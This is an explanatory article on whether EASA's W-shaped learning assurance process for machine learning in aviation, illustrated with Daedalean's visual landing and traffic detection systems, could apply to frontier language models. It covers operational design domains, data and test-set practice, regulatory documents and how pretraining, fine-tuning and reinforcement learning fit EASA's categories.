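# Whether EASA's W-shaped learning assurance process scales to frontier model development

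## What are learning assurance and frontier model development?

Learning assurance is a way of gaining confidence in software whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) devised it for machine learning in aviation. Companies carry it out by following the W-shaped process, named after the shape of EASA's diagram. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them on a large share of the public web and offer them for almost any task that a person can describe in words. EASA had much smaller systems in mind, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image, and how much of its process would work for frontier models is an open question.

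EASA writes the common safety and environmental rules for civil aviation in Europe and approves new aircraft designs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains that EASA also inspects how member states apply the rules, while national authorities license pilots and certify individual aircraft. A company that asks for approval, the applicant, has to bring evidence about the product, such as test results, and about how its engineers developed it.

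Regulators began to require evidence about development as aircraft systems became more complex, according to the history in *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 guidance on the safety of aeroplane systems. Early systems had to meet specific requirements or survive any single fault. In 1982, as designers gave more safety-critical functions to more complicated systems, the FAA began to attach probabilities to failures. In 1998, an advisory group worried that methods suited to simple systems might miss problems in highly integrated, software-based ones. Regulators and applicants turned to development assurance for these systems. The FAA defines this as all planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation, so that the system meets its safety objectives. *Development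 Assurance Principles for Aerospace Vehicles and Systems* (2022), from EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, includes products that nobody can fully analyse or test among the cases that need such a process.

Even simple software falls into that group. A function with only two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible input pairs, and a computer trying a billion pairs per second would need about 585 years to test them all.

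### The V-model

Development assurance is usually drawn as a V. For example, an altitude alerter is a simple avionics function that warns the crew when the aircraft drifts away from the altitude they selected. At the top left of the V, engineers write down that the aircraft needs to give this warning early enough for the crew to react. From this they derive a system requirement, such as a tone within one second of the aircraft being more than 300 feet from the selected altitude (all numbers here are illustrative). They then derive software requirements to read the altitude ten times a second, subtract the selected altitude, and raise the alert after five successive readings outside the limit. A design follows, and at the bottom of the V a programmer writes perhaps a dozen lines of code.

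The right side of the V is verification, which proceeds from the bottom up. Testers run the code on readings of 299, 300 and 301 feet, and on sequences of four and five readings outside the limit, and compare the results with the software requirements. They run the program on the actual flight computer to see whether it keeps up with ten readings a second. Then they connect a real altimeter and a real tone generator to check the one-second limit, and finally test the function in an aircraft. Each set of tests on the right checks the requirements at the same level on the left.

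Traceability links the two sides. For each requirement, the engineers record which code implements it and which test checks it, and for each piece of code, they record which requirement it serves. These records show where a function is missing because a requirement has no code. They also show where code serves no requirement and might do something in flight that nobody has analysed. An inspector who asks why the number five is in the program can trace it to the half-second of readings, then to the one-second limit, and then to the crew's need for time.

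An EASA certification memorandum refers applicants to ED-79B, also published as ARP4754B, as an example of a structured approach for whole systems, and leaves software and electronic hardware to separate guidance. The main software standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C.

### Failure rates and assurance levels

The amount of this work an applicant has to do depends on what would happen if the function failed. Regulators sort failures by severity and limit how often each class may occur. *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on the FAA's guidance, matches these classes with assurance levels, and the training company Sassofia (2024) reproduces the numerical ranges from EASA's equivalent guidance.

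| Severity of the failure | How often it may occur | Order of probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less | A |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less | B |
| Major | Remote | 10^-5 or less | C |
| Minor | Probable | no limit in these ranges | D |
| No safety effect | Any | none | E |

The US rule *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines the terms by how often a failure is expected over the life of an aeroplane type. A remote failure will probably never happen to a given aeroplane, but may happen several times across a number of aeroplanes of the type. An extremely remote failure may happen a few times in the life of the whole type, and an extremely improbable one is not expected to happen at all. If 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 60,000 hours, a failure with a probability of 10^-9 per hour would be expected 0.06 times over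 the type's 6 × 10^7 hours.

The figure of 10^-9 is partly a convention. Nobody can tell whether an aeroplane meets an overall target without analysing all its systems together. According to another Sassofia (2024) page, regulators therefore assumed an arbitrary number of potential catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane, about a hundred. Dividing an overall target of 10^-7 per flight hour equally among them gives 10^-9 for each.

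These probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random. A programming error is in the code from the first day and produces the same wrong output whenever the input that triggers it arrives. Testing cannot demonstrate the rate either, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10^9 hours would take about 3 × 10^9 hours of operation without it, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Aviation therefore replaces the number with a process. Replying to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA explained that for development errors it translates an objective such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, for instance Level A. Airbus had objected that an assurance level is not a safety objective, and EASA accepted the comment in part.

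The level determines how much work is required. DO-178C has 71 objectives for software at Level A and 26 at Level D. At Level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. At Level D, they don't have to measure how much of the code their tests exercise.

So the claim for Level A software is that people who work in this way leave few dangerous errors behind, not that anyone has measured a failure rate of 10^-9. That claim rests on long experience with conventional code, and experience with learned components is short. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA gave limited operational experience as a reason for not accepting such components at Levels A and B for the time being.

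### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Cima and colleagues worked through the example of a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. A function f gives the correct answer for each image x, but nobody can write f as a program. Developers can instead collect pairs of an image and its answer, (x, f(x) + δ), where δ stands for small errors in measurement or labelling. Training on these pairs produces an approximation of f, written f̂, which is used in flight.

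The V-model still works down to the level of the whole network, f̂. Engineers can require the system to report traffic within a certain distance and trace that requirement to the network. They cannot trace it to individual weights, of which there are often millions, because the only explanation for a weight's value is that it reduced the average error on the training examples. The program that runs the network is traceable, but it consists mostly of multiplications and additions that would be the same for a network trained to do something else. Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help much, because a single image runs nearly all of it.

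In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) made the same point in general terms. It said that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by deriving lower requirements from higher ones, and that they cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it.

Learning assurance is EASA's response. Issue 02 defines it, in paraphrase, as all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The AI/ML constituent (the bounded set of hardware and software that contains the model and its pre- and post-processing) must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. This definition closely follows that of development assurance, but the errors are now errors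 in a learning process. "A stated level of performance" allows for a model that will sometimes be wrong, whereas the altitude alerter either meets its requirement or does not. The definition also adds generalisation, meaning adequate performance on inputs that were not in the training data, which is rarely an issue for ordinary code.

The W came out of two projects that EASA ran with Daedalean, a Swiss company building flight software based on neural networks. EASA had set up an AI task force in October 2018, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), and the first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020. That project's 2020 report used a visual landing guidance system as its example. In its announcement of the second report, EASA (2021) called the W an essential finding of the first project and described it as an adaptation of the V. The W adds steps between the requirements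 on the left and their verification on the right. These steps cover managing data, training and checking the model, and turning the trained model into the version that runs on board. The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used the traffic detection network and worked out the implementation steps.

The partners thus designed the process around supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, and around vision systems with one function each. Cima and colleagues considered most of their findings generic to machine learning and reported successful trials of the W in other aviation applications. These trials are some evidence that the process works elsewhere in aviation but weak evidence about very different models, and one of the two partners had products it hoped to certify. A later draft, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement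 learning but is still a proposal.

### How developers make a frontier model

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented two of its models in unusual detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Stronger models now exist, but the reports still give a fair idea of the stages of development and typical sizes.

Developers first gather a corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, then use automatic tools to remove duplicates, spam, low-quality pages and some harmful or private material. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One person reading without a break would need roughly 80,000 years to read that much text, so people can inspect only samples of it.

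In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token throughout the corpus. At each position it assigns a probability p to the token that actually follows, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −log p. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The corpus can be so large because the next token serves as the label, so no one has to label the text. V3 has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are used to process any one token. The pretrained model continues text fluently, but it is not yet an assistant and may answer a question with more questions.

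Post-training turns it into one, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score r. They commonly assume that people prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). They then train the main model to produce responses that score highly on this estimate of human preferences, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

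Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding problems with tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely without prescribing how to reach the answer. DeepSeek built R1 from the pretrained V3 this way, alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It first fine-tuned the model on a small set of worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It then fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by DeepSeek's own models, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also took account of human preferences.

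At deployment, the developer wraps the model in other software. This software gives the model standing instructions, often filters its inputs and outputs, and may connect it to a search engine, a program that runs code, or a user's files and email. With such tools, the model can work as an agent, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next action over many steps. The developer's customers then build their own products on the model, for purposes the developer may never learn about.

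In the W-shaped process, an applicant such as an avionics company decides what a component is for and then assembles data to match. Frontier developers such as DeepSeek work in nearly the opposite order, assembling the data first and discovering many of the uses afterwards.

Whether the process scales therefore depends on whether a frontier developer could follow it at all, at this size and with this order of work, and whether following it would show that the model is safe. For the altitude alerter, the two questions hardly differ, since its requirements describe nearly everything it can do. For a frontier model, they can have different answers. A developer could record the origin of every document in its corpus and still not know what the model will do as an agent with access to a company's email. A regulator would learn a great deal from a precise statement of the conditions in which the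 model may operate, but a company that sells a general-purpose assistant may be unable to write one.

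## How does the W-shaped process work, step by step?

The W is two Vs joined in the middle. Engineers start at the top left with requirements, work down through data to training, and come back up by testing the trained model. They go down again to convert the model for the flight computer, then up through tests of the converted version to the requirements for the whole system. Above a dotted line on EASA's diagram, engineers use ordinary development assurance, and below it they follow EASA's objectives for learned components. The conventional parts of the system go through a normal V at the same time.

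The objective numbers used here come from Issue 02 of the concept paper, since EASA still called its successor "proposed" in September 2026.

| Phase | Objectives | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and requirements | DA-01 to DA-09 | Plan, requirements, operational design domain, data quality requirements |
| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Labelled, traceable data in three separate sets |
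| Learning process management | LM-01 to LM-04 | Model description, targets for training, generalisation bounds |
| Training | LM-05 to LM-07 | Training curves, validation results, repeated runs |
| Learning process verification | LM-08 to LM-15 | Test results, stability and robustness checks, final model description |
| Implementation and inference model verification | IMP-01 to IMP-11 | Record of each conversion, tests of the converted model |
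| Verification of verification | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 | Confirmation that the data and tests covered what they should |

### The example: a visual landing system

EASA works through these objectives for Daedalean's visual landing system, which helps pilots of small aircraft line up with a runway in daylight and good visibility. A forward-looking camera is its only external sensor. The system detects hard-surface runways in the image, and the pilot selects one. During the final descent, it shows how far the aircraft is left or right of the correct path and how far above or below it, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does. The pilot still flies the aircraft.

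In this system, neural networks only find the runway in the image and work out its geometry. Ordinary software prepares the images, calculates the aircraft's position from the geometry, smooths successive estimates and decides whether to show guidance. Most of the system can therefore go through the conventional V-shaped process.

EASA did not intend its examples to be complete. This one lacks a full set of requirements, although EASA says they would be a central part of a real assessment. Daedalean flew a prototype in Florida in March 2021 with FAA staff on board, so there is flight evidence for some steps but only a plan for others.

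### Requirements and the operational design domain

The applicant first plans how to meet every later objective (DA-01), then collects the requirements for the AI/ML constituent (DA-02). These include performance, security, interfaces, and tasks during operation, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs and recording data.

Next, the applicant defines the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges of conditions in which the constituent is designed to work (DA-03). For the landing system, six parameters come from the flight (altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather) and two from the camera (brightness and contrast), and each needs a range. In the version Daedalean flew, the distance to the runway was between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles, the glide slope angle was between 2.5 and 8 degrees, visibility was at least 4 kilometres, and the sun was more than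 5 degrees above the horizon. One range may depend on another, and the applicant may choose narrower ranges than the surrounding system's if the network performs well only in part of them.

The applicant also writes data quality requirements (DA-04), which state how accurate the data and labels must be, where the data may come from, how completely it must cover the ODD, and how independent the training and test data must be of each other.

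Experts then review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete (DA-07). This is the main defence against an overlooked condition, which the later steps would not reveal. If nobody listed the position of the sun, nobody would deliberately collect images in failing light or test the network on them, and the test results could still look excellent. During the evening flight in Florida, the system detected the runway later and later as the light faded. On the last landing, well outside its design conditions, it did not engage at all.

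Decisions in later steps can create new requirements. Suppose the developers find during training that the network needs a higher minimum brightness than planned. They have to pass this limit to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment (DA-08, DA-09), who may find that the aircraft will often operate below it.

EASA says what the applicant should achieve in this step but leaves the method open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers lacked guidance on deriving the network's ODD from the operating conditions of the whole system. It proposes a five-step method that records each parameter's range and distribution in tables. Applied to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of data, the method produced a more detailed ODD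 than earlier ones for the same task. The added detail makes omissions easier to notice but does not prove that the ODD is complete.

### Collecting, labelling and dividing the data

The ODD determines which data the applicant must collect (DM-01). Daedalean flew approaches to runways in Europe and Florida and recorded images. People then marked the four corners of the runway in every image to provide the correct answers for the network (DM-02). To catch labelling mistakes, Daedalean had several people label and check independently, compared the labels with other data, and inspected samples under ISO 2859-1, a standard for deciding whether to accept a batch.

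Data preparation comes next (DM-03, DM-04). Daedalean converted the raw images to a standard colour format, removed irrelevant parts and sometimes adjusted brightness or contrast. Software could repeat each operation exactly, and the team kept a record of the changes. An engineer who finds a strange image in the training data can therefore trace it to the original and see whether the camera or the preparation caused the problem. DM-05, which covers features that engineers design by hand, did not apply because the network learns its own.

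The applicant then divides the data into three sets (DM-06). Developers use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model. They keep the test set to measure the chosen model's performance at the end.

Daedalean considered runways and landings when dividing the images, so that the validation and test sets would include runways the network had never seen. The camera took six pictures a second, so each picture was nearly identical to its neighbours. A random split would have left almost every test image with a near copy in the training set, and the network could have scored well by memorising particular runways. A separate group created the test set, and the developers had no access to it.

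Throughout this work the applicant checks the data against the data quality requirements (DM-07). Completeness is the hardest to check. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of each ODD parameter into bands, combine the bands into boxes and count the data points in each box. Eight parameters with ten bands each give 10^8 boxes, so a million images could cover at most one per cent of them.

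Filling every box would still not account for the background of an image, because no parameter describes it. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background. While cruising between airports in Florida, Daedalean's system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway with two ends.

A data set is representative if conditions appear in it in the proportions expected in operation. It could contain every kind of weather and still be unrepresentative because almost all the days are clear. For single parameters such as altitude, standard statistical tests can compare the distribution in the data with the expected one. For images, EASA describes a function that estimates the probability that a set of data came from the intended conditions. The function should give a high probability for suitable images and a low one for unsuitable images, and checking this needs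 no labels. Daedalean used a published method called ODIN for this. However, someone has to supply the unsuitable images for the check and may overlook some kinds, such as a river with two bridges.

### Preparing and running the training

Before training, the applicant describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and writes down how training will proceed and what counts as success (LM-02). These descriptions cover the model type, the loss that training will reduce, the starting weights, acceptable levels of robustness, and expected performance on each of the three data sets. The applicant must also confirm that the model will not keep learning in operation. If the developers set the targets after seeing the results, they could choose ones the model had already met.

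For the landing system, EASA considers precision and recall for recognising runways. Precision is the share of reported runways that are real, and recall is the share of real runways that the system reports. For locating a runway, EASA considers the Jaccard distance between the predicted box and the correct one. This is one minus the ratio of the boxes' overlap to the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 10 pixels, they share 9,000 pixels and cover 11,000, so the distance is 1 − 9,000/11,000, or about 0.18.

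The applicant must also explain how the training loss relates to the performance that matters. In this system, a small error in the position of a runway corner can cause a large error in the estimated altitude, so a network could score well on average overlap and still give poor guidance.

Training tools can also introduce errors. Under LM-03, the applicant states how far it relies on them and qualifies them accordingly. Daedalean trained with TensorFlow, an open-source library, on Nvidia processors. It relied on these tools as little as possible and planned to test the finished model thoroughly instead. LM-04 requires a generalisation bound, a probabilistic limit on the gap between the error measured in development and the error on unseen data. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

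During training, developers try different settings, compare the results on the validation set and repeat until the model reaches its targets. They record the training curves and validation scores (LM-05). Daedalean put these in a "learning accomplishment summary". If developers shrink the model after training, such as by removing weights or storing them with fewer digits, they record the effect on its behaviour (LM-06).

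LM-07 concerns bias and variance. Bias is error that comes from a model being too simple, and more data does not remove it. Variance is how much a model would change if it were trained on slightly different examples. Very flexible models may have high variance because they can fit the peculiarities of their training examples. Neural networks usually have low bias but are prone to high variance. Daedalean trained its network several times on altered versions of the training data and looked for similar scores, to check that its result did not depend on a small group of images.

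### Testing the trained model, and going back

Now the developers use the test set for the first time (LM-09) and pass the measured performance to the safety assessment. They also check that bias and variance are acceptable (LM-08), test the model against its requirements (LM-10), and compare its results on the test data with the generalisation bound they predicted (LM-14).

For the landing system, the requirements concern errors over sequences of images. Errors in consecutive images are not independent, because whatever confuses the network in one image is usually still there a sixth of a second later. If one image in a hundred gave a wrong position, five wrong images in a row would therefore be more likely than the 10^-10 calculated by assuming independence. The smoothing software can remove one bad estimate, but a long run of bad estimates in the same direction would look like real movement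 of the aircraft.

In the remaining tests, the applicant examines whether small changes in the training data or the starting weights produce a different model (LM-11). It also checks that the trained model's answers stay stable under ordinary input noise across the whole ODD (LM-12), and that the model copes with adverse conditions, inputs outside the ODD and inputs designed to mislead it (LM-13). Finally, the applicant writes the model description that the implementers will work from (LM-15).

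The landing example is limited here. Daedalean used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. They could reveal, for example, that the network relied on an object beside the runway. Daedalean also calculated how errors in the network's output would change the estimated position of the aircraft. Safety assessors can use this to judge how much harm an error could do, but not how often fog or glare would cause one.

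If the model falls short, the developers go back to an earlier step. They may need more images taken in low sun, or a different loss function. EASA warns that a new iteration may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant has to create another independent one.

Developers who change a model after seeing its test results are, in effect, using the test set for training. This can mislead them even if they never look at a test image. Suppose a team builds 20 models, each with a true error rate of 5 per cent, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Chance alone moves each measured rate by about 0.7 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically score about 3.7 per cent. The team would choose that model and report 3.7 per cent, although its error rate in flight would still be 5 per cent.

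Cima and colleagues corrected the wording of the first Daedalean report, which was unclear on this point. They explained that repeated training and validation happen without the test set, and that developers who evaluate several models on the test set have to control this carefully. Replacing the test set for a landing system requires more flights and more labelling, so a team under pressure has a reason to decide that its latest change was too small to require a new one.

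### From the trained model to the flight computer

Before the trained model leaves the computers it was trained on, developers set requirements for the inference model, the version that will run on board. These requirements cover properties such as memory use, maximum running time and how far its answers may differ from the trained model's (IMP-01). Developers check these requirements and the model description (IMP-02) and pass any new requirements to the safety assessment (IMP-03).

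The developers then freeze the weights, remove the parts used only for training and convert the model to a format that the flight computer can use. They may also change the model's arithmetic. For each change, they explain why it does not affect the model's behaviour beyond the permitted tolerance (IMP-04). If a change does, they have to return to the learning phase and assess it there before verifying the model again.

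The program that runs the model goes through ordinary software and hardware assurance (IMP-05). This works for conventional chips, but EASA says graphics processors, which many neural networks run on, need their own guidance. Their parts can interfere with one another in complicated ways, and their timing can vary between runs.

Next, the applicant checks that the conversion preserved the model's properties (IMP-06) and examines the differences between the training computers and the computer used for verification (IMP-07). It then reruns the test set on the inference model (IMP-08) and repeats the stability and robustness tests (IMP-09, IMP-10). Finally, it tests the constituent against its requirements, on the flight computer and then with the actual sensors or representative connections to them (IMP-11).

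These later tests can find faults that the earlier ones cannot. In Florida the prototype ran on an onboard computer that could search for the runway at most once every 1.4 seconds. When the pilot turned sharply, the system lost the runway for a few seconds before finding it again. Running the same network on stored images with no time limit would not have revealed this. Daedalean planned to do most of its verification on the inference model, which would also catch errors from the training tools, but it never did this verification on production hardware.

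### Checking that the checks were complete

The last step below the dotted line is what EASA calls verification of verification. It looks for gaps in the testing by measuring coverage of the ODD and the requirements, because measuring how much of the code the tests run helps little with a neural network.

Under DM-08, the applicant reconsiders whether the ODD was right, confirms that all three data sets met their requirements, and checks that the test set covers the whole ODD. Under LM-16 and IMP-12, it confirms that its test procedures and results are correct, that the tests cover every requirement, and that it measured performance for all pairs of ODD parameters. Eight parameters with ten bands each form 28 pairs with 100 combinations per pair, or 2,800 in all, far fewer than the 10^8 boxes above. However, the applicant may miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low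 sun, a wet runway and a steep approach.

Daedalean left its test images unlabelled until the test phase to show that nobody had used them too early. Developers could not have scored a model on them without labels.

Engineers then return to conventional assurance and verify the constituent's requirements in the complete system (DA-10). Throughout the process, they keep every version of the data, models and tools under configuration management (CM-01) and use quality assurance procedures to confirm that the work followed the plans (QA-01). Issue 02 has separate objectives for applicants who start from a pre-trained model.

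### What the MLEAP project tried

Several objectives require evidence that nobody had an established way to provide, such as evidence that a data set is complete. To find methods, EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues published the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024.

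They used three aviation tasks. One was to transcribe air traffic controllers' spoken instructions with at most 10 per cent of the words wrong, despite background noise and French or Chinese accents. Another was to find damage such as dents and lightning strikes in images of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. The third was to train neural networks to reproduce the answers in the large lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. They used data and models from Airbus as well as openly available ones.

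The researchers reviewed existing generalisation bounds and common mistakes in model development. Some measures used to predict generalisation, based on the size of a network's weights, were negatively correlated with it. An applicant relying on such a measure could choose the worse of two models and have a calculation to justify the choice. Other mistakes included dividing the data badly and choosing an unsuitable loss.

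They studied how robust performance is to corrupted or naturally noisy inputs. They distinguished changes to individual pixels from changes to objects, scenes or whole scenarios, since a model may tolerate grainy images and still fail when an unfamiliar vehicle is parked beside the runway. Mathematical proof is the strongest available evidence, but EASA noted in Issue 02 that the proof methods seemed limited to local evaluations. For example, a proof might establish that no small change to one photograph alters the model's answer, but it would not cover a photograph of a different runway.

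Completeness and representativeness were even harder to assess. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect them, drew on over 80 references, and tried methods on small practice data sets, then larger ones, and finally the aviation tasks. EASA had already taken several methods from the project's interim report. One compresses the data into a two- or three-dimensional plot to find empty areas. Another identifies kinds of data so complex that the set probably contains too few examples of them, and a third measures how similar the training and test sets are.

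Galibert and colleagues found most of these methods useful, but none could measure completeness or representativeness directly. None could isolate any of the factors they had identified, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. They recommended starting from the ODD to decide which data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what was missing. People who know the task therefore still have to judge whether a data set is complete enough, even for a network with a single function.

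The methods gave results for tables of numbers and for images, but the experiments produced nothing helpful for speech, the task closest to the open-ended language that frontier models handle.

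## What does EASA's guidance cover today, and what does it exclude?

No European regulation yet requires the W-shaped process. EASA has described it in concept papers and in a proposal for future rules, and industry bodies are writing a matching standard. These documents cover different kinds of machine learning, and most exclude large language models, the type behind today's frontier assistants. EASA's newest draft reportedly includes them, but only where a failure would do limited harm.

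### The documents and their legal weight

In Issue 02 of the concept paper, EASA stated that the text was not yet definitive or detailed guidance. An applicant may still have to deal with it, because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document used in a single certification project to settle how the product will meet the rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA had already used the concept paper this way with several manufacturers and equipment suppliers, and they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

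EASA is now turning Issue 02 into rules, partly because of the EU AI Act. Article 108 of the Act amends aviation law so that EASA's rules must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data governance, transparency and human oversight. In *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA plans to write a general framework with supporting guidance, then adapt the regulations for each field, including aircraft design, air operations, pilot licensing and air traffic management.

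The general framework is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published by EASA on 10 November 2025, which contains proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) gave the consultation period as three months. A second NPA, planned for 2026, would link the framework to the existing regulations. Until then, aircraft designers have only a general proposal that no airworthiness rule refers to. EASA's list of its recent AI work for the September 2026 conference included neither a second NPA nor a final decision on the first.

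Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its roadmap. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit facts and rules) and "Level 3" systems, which operate with little or no human involvement.

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are jointly writing the industry standard, which will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. But in autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Applicants therefore have no published industry standard for learning assurance and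 have to agree their methods with the regulator for each project.

### Limits on criticality and learning technique

EASA excludes learned components at Levels A and B, so they cannot be used for any function whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. In conventional development, engineers can sometimes assign a lower level to a part if an independent part would catch its failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow this reduction for a learned component merely because it is one part of a larger system. On this reading, a company could not put filters and monitors around a frontier model and then ask for a lower level for the model itself.

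Issue 02 also sets limits according to how a model learns:

- Supervised learning is acceptable up to Level C.
- Unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for structure in data that has no correct answers attached, is acceptable only at Level D.
- Reinforcement learning has to wait for later guidance.
- Online learning, in which a model's weights change during operation, is not acceptable at all.

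Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's initial position more strictly still, as accepting only models trained offline with supervised learning.

The NPA keeps most of these limits. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the NPA covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid AI and generative AI for later. In *Navigating the Runway*, from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA says it will at first limit how critical an AI system may be. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process, but the model may not keep learning in service.

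The draft standard is narrower than Issue 02. Its first edition covers only supervised learning with fixed weights, up to Level C and the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. Applicants cannot use it if the safety assessment requires a higher level. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second edition, and EUROCAE plans to finish a study of the necessary changes by June 2027.

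The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors. EUROCAE is preparing separate reports on both. These omissions would matter more for a language model than they do for a runway detector. An attacker can hide instructions to a language model in a web page, and a pilot may believe a wrong answer because it is well written.

### Where the frontier training stages fall

A frontier developer would have to work out which of EASA's categories each stage of training belongs to. Supervised fine-tuning is supervised learning, and so is training the reward model in RLHF, where people's choices are the labels. The rest of RLHF is reinforcement learning, as is training on problems with checkable answers.

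Pretraining is harder to classify. Machine-learning researchers often call it self-supervised learning, because the targets come from the text itself. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, names only supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Pretraining could be called supervised, because every position in the text has a target and the loss measures how far the prediction was from it, much as in the runway network. It could also be called unsupervised, because nobody labelled the text or decided that the next word was the right answer.

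If pretraining counts as supervised, Issue 02 would allow it up to Level C and the draft standard would apply. The developer would then have to verify the labels, which would pass almost automatically because each label is just the next word in the text. If a web page wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is still the correct label. A model that gave it a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11 there, while a model that gave it only 0.05, because it had learned about Canberra elsewhere, would have a loss of 3.0. Most pages name the right city, so a model trained on the whole corpus will probably learn the right answer, but checking the labels would show only that the software copied the text correctly.

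If pretraining counts as unsupervised, Issue 02 would allow it only at Level D, where a failure has minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew. The draft standard would not apply. With no labels to verify, the developer would need other evidence that the model had learned what was intended.

Treating pretraining as unsupervised learning better fits the purpose of the limits. In the landing system, labels are useful evidence because they mark the runway corners that the system has to find in flight. The next word of a web page is usually not what a user of an assistant wants, so pretraining targets provide little evidence about the job the model will do. Calling these targets labels would allow a more critical use without giving the regulator more reason for confidence.

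The table shows where the stages fall if only the learning technique matters.

| Training stage | Issue 02 | NPA 2025-07 | ED-324 draft | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, if supervised | Up to Level C | Covered | Up to Level C | Covered |
| Pretraining, if unsupervised | Level D only | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Up to Level C | Covered | Up to Level C | Covered |
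| Training the reward model | Up to Level C | Covered | Up to Level C | Covered |
| Reinforcement learning, in RLHF or on checkable problems | Deferred | Left for later | Left for second edition | Covered |

If the guidance excludes any stage of a model's training, it probably excludes the finished model too, because each stage changes the weights that the next one starts from. DeepSeek trained R1 with two rounds of reinforcement learning, so Issue 02 would not cover the model, regardless of how EASA classified its pretraining. A developer could stay within the permitted techniques by stopping after supervised fine-tuning, but the model would lack the training that makes current frontier models good at long chains of reasoning.

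### Large language models

Another reason Issue 02 excludes large language models is that EASA left hybrid AI, which combines approaches such as machine learning and symbolic AI, for later issues. EASA classifies generative AI that uses large language models as hybrid, and Waller's slides from November 2025 also give language models as an example of hybrid AI.

The hybrid classification is odd, because a language model on its own is a deep neural network with no separate base of facts or rules. "Hybrid" better describes a complete product in which the model calls a calculator or searches a database. Waller's slides also give natural language processing as an example of deep learning, which Issue 02 covers. The speech transcription network that the MLEAP researchers studied would presumably be in scope, but it is unclear how large or general such a network would have to become before EASA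 treated it as a large language model.

Proposed Issue 03 reportedly removes this exclusion. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft's opening chapters, says that EASA now includes large language models. Applicants could use ready-made models if they carefully evaluated the models' performance and kept to strict limits on criticality. The scope is still narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, and EASA considers artificial general intelligence impossible to certify at present. This account is second-hand, and EASA may change the draft after the consultation.

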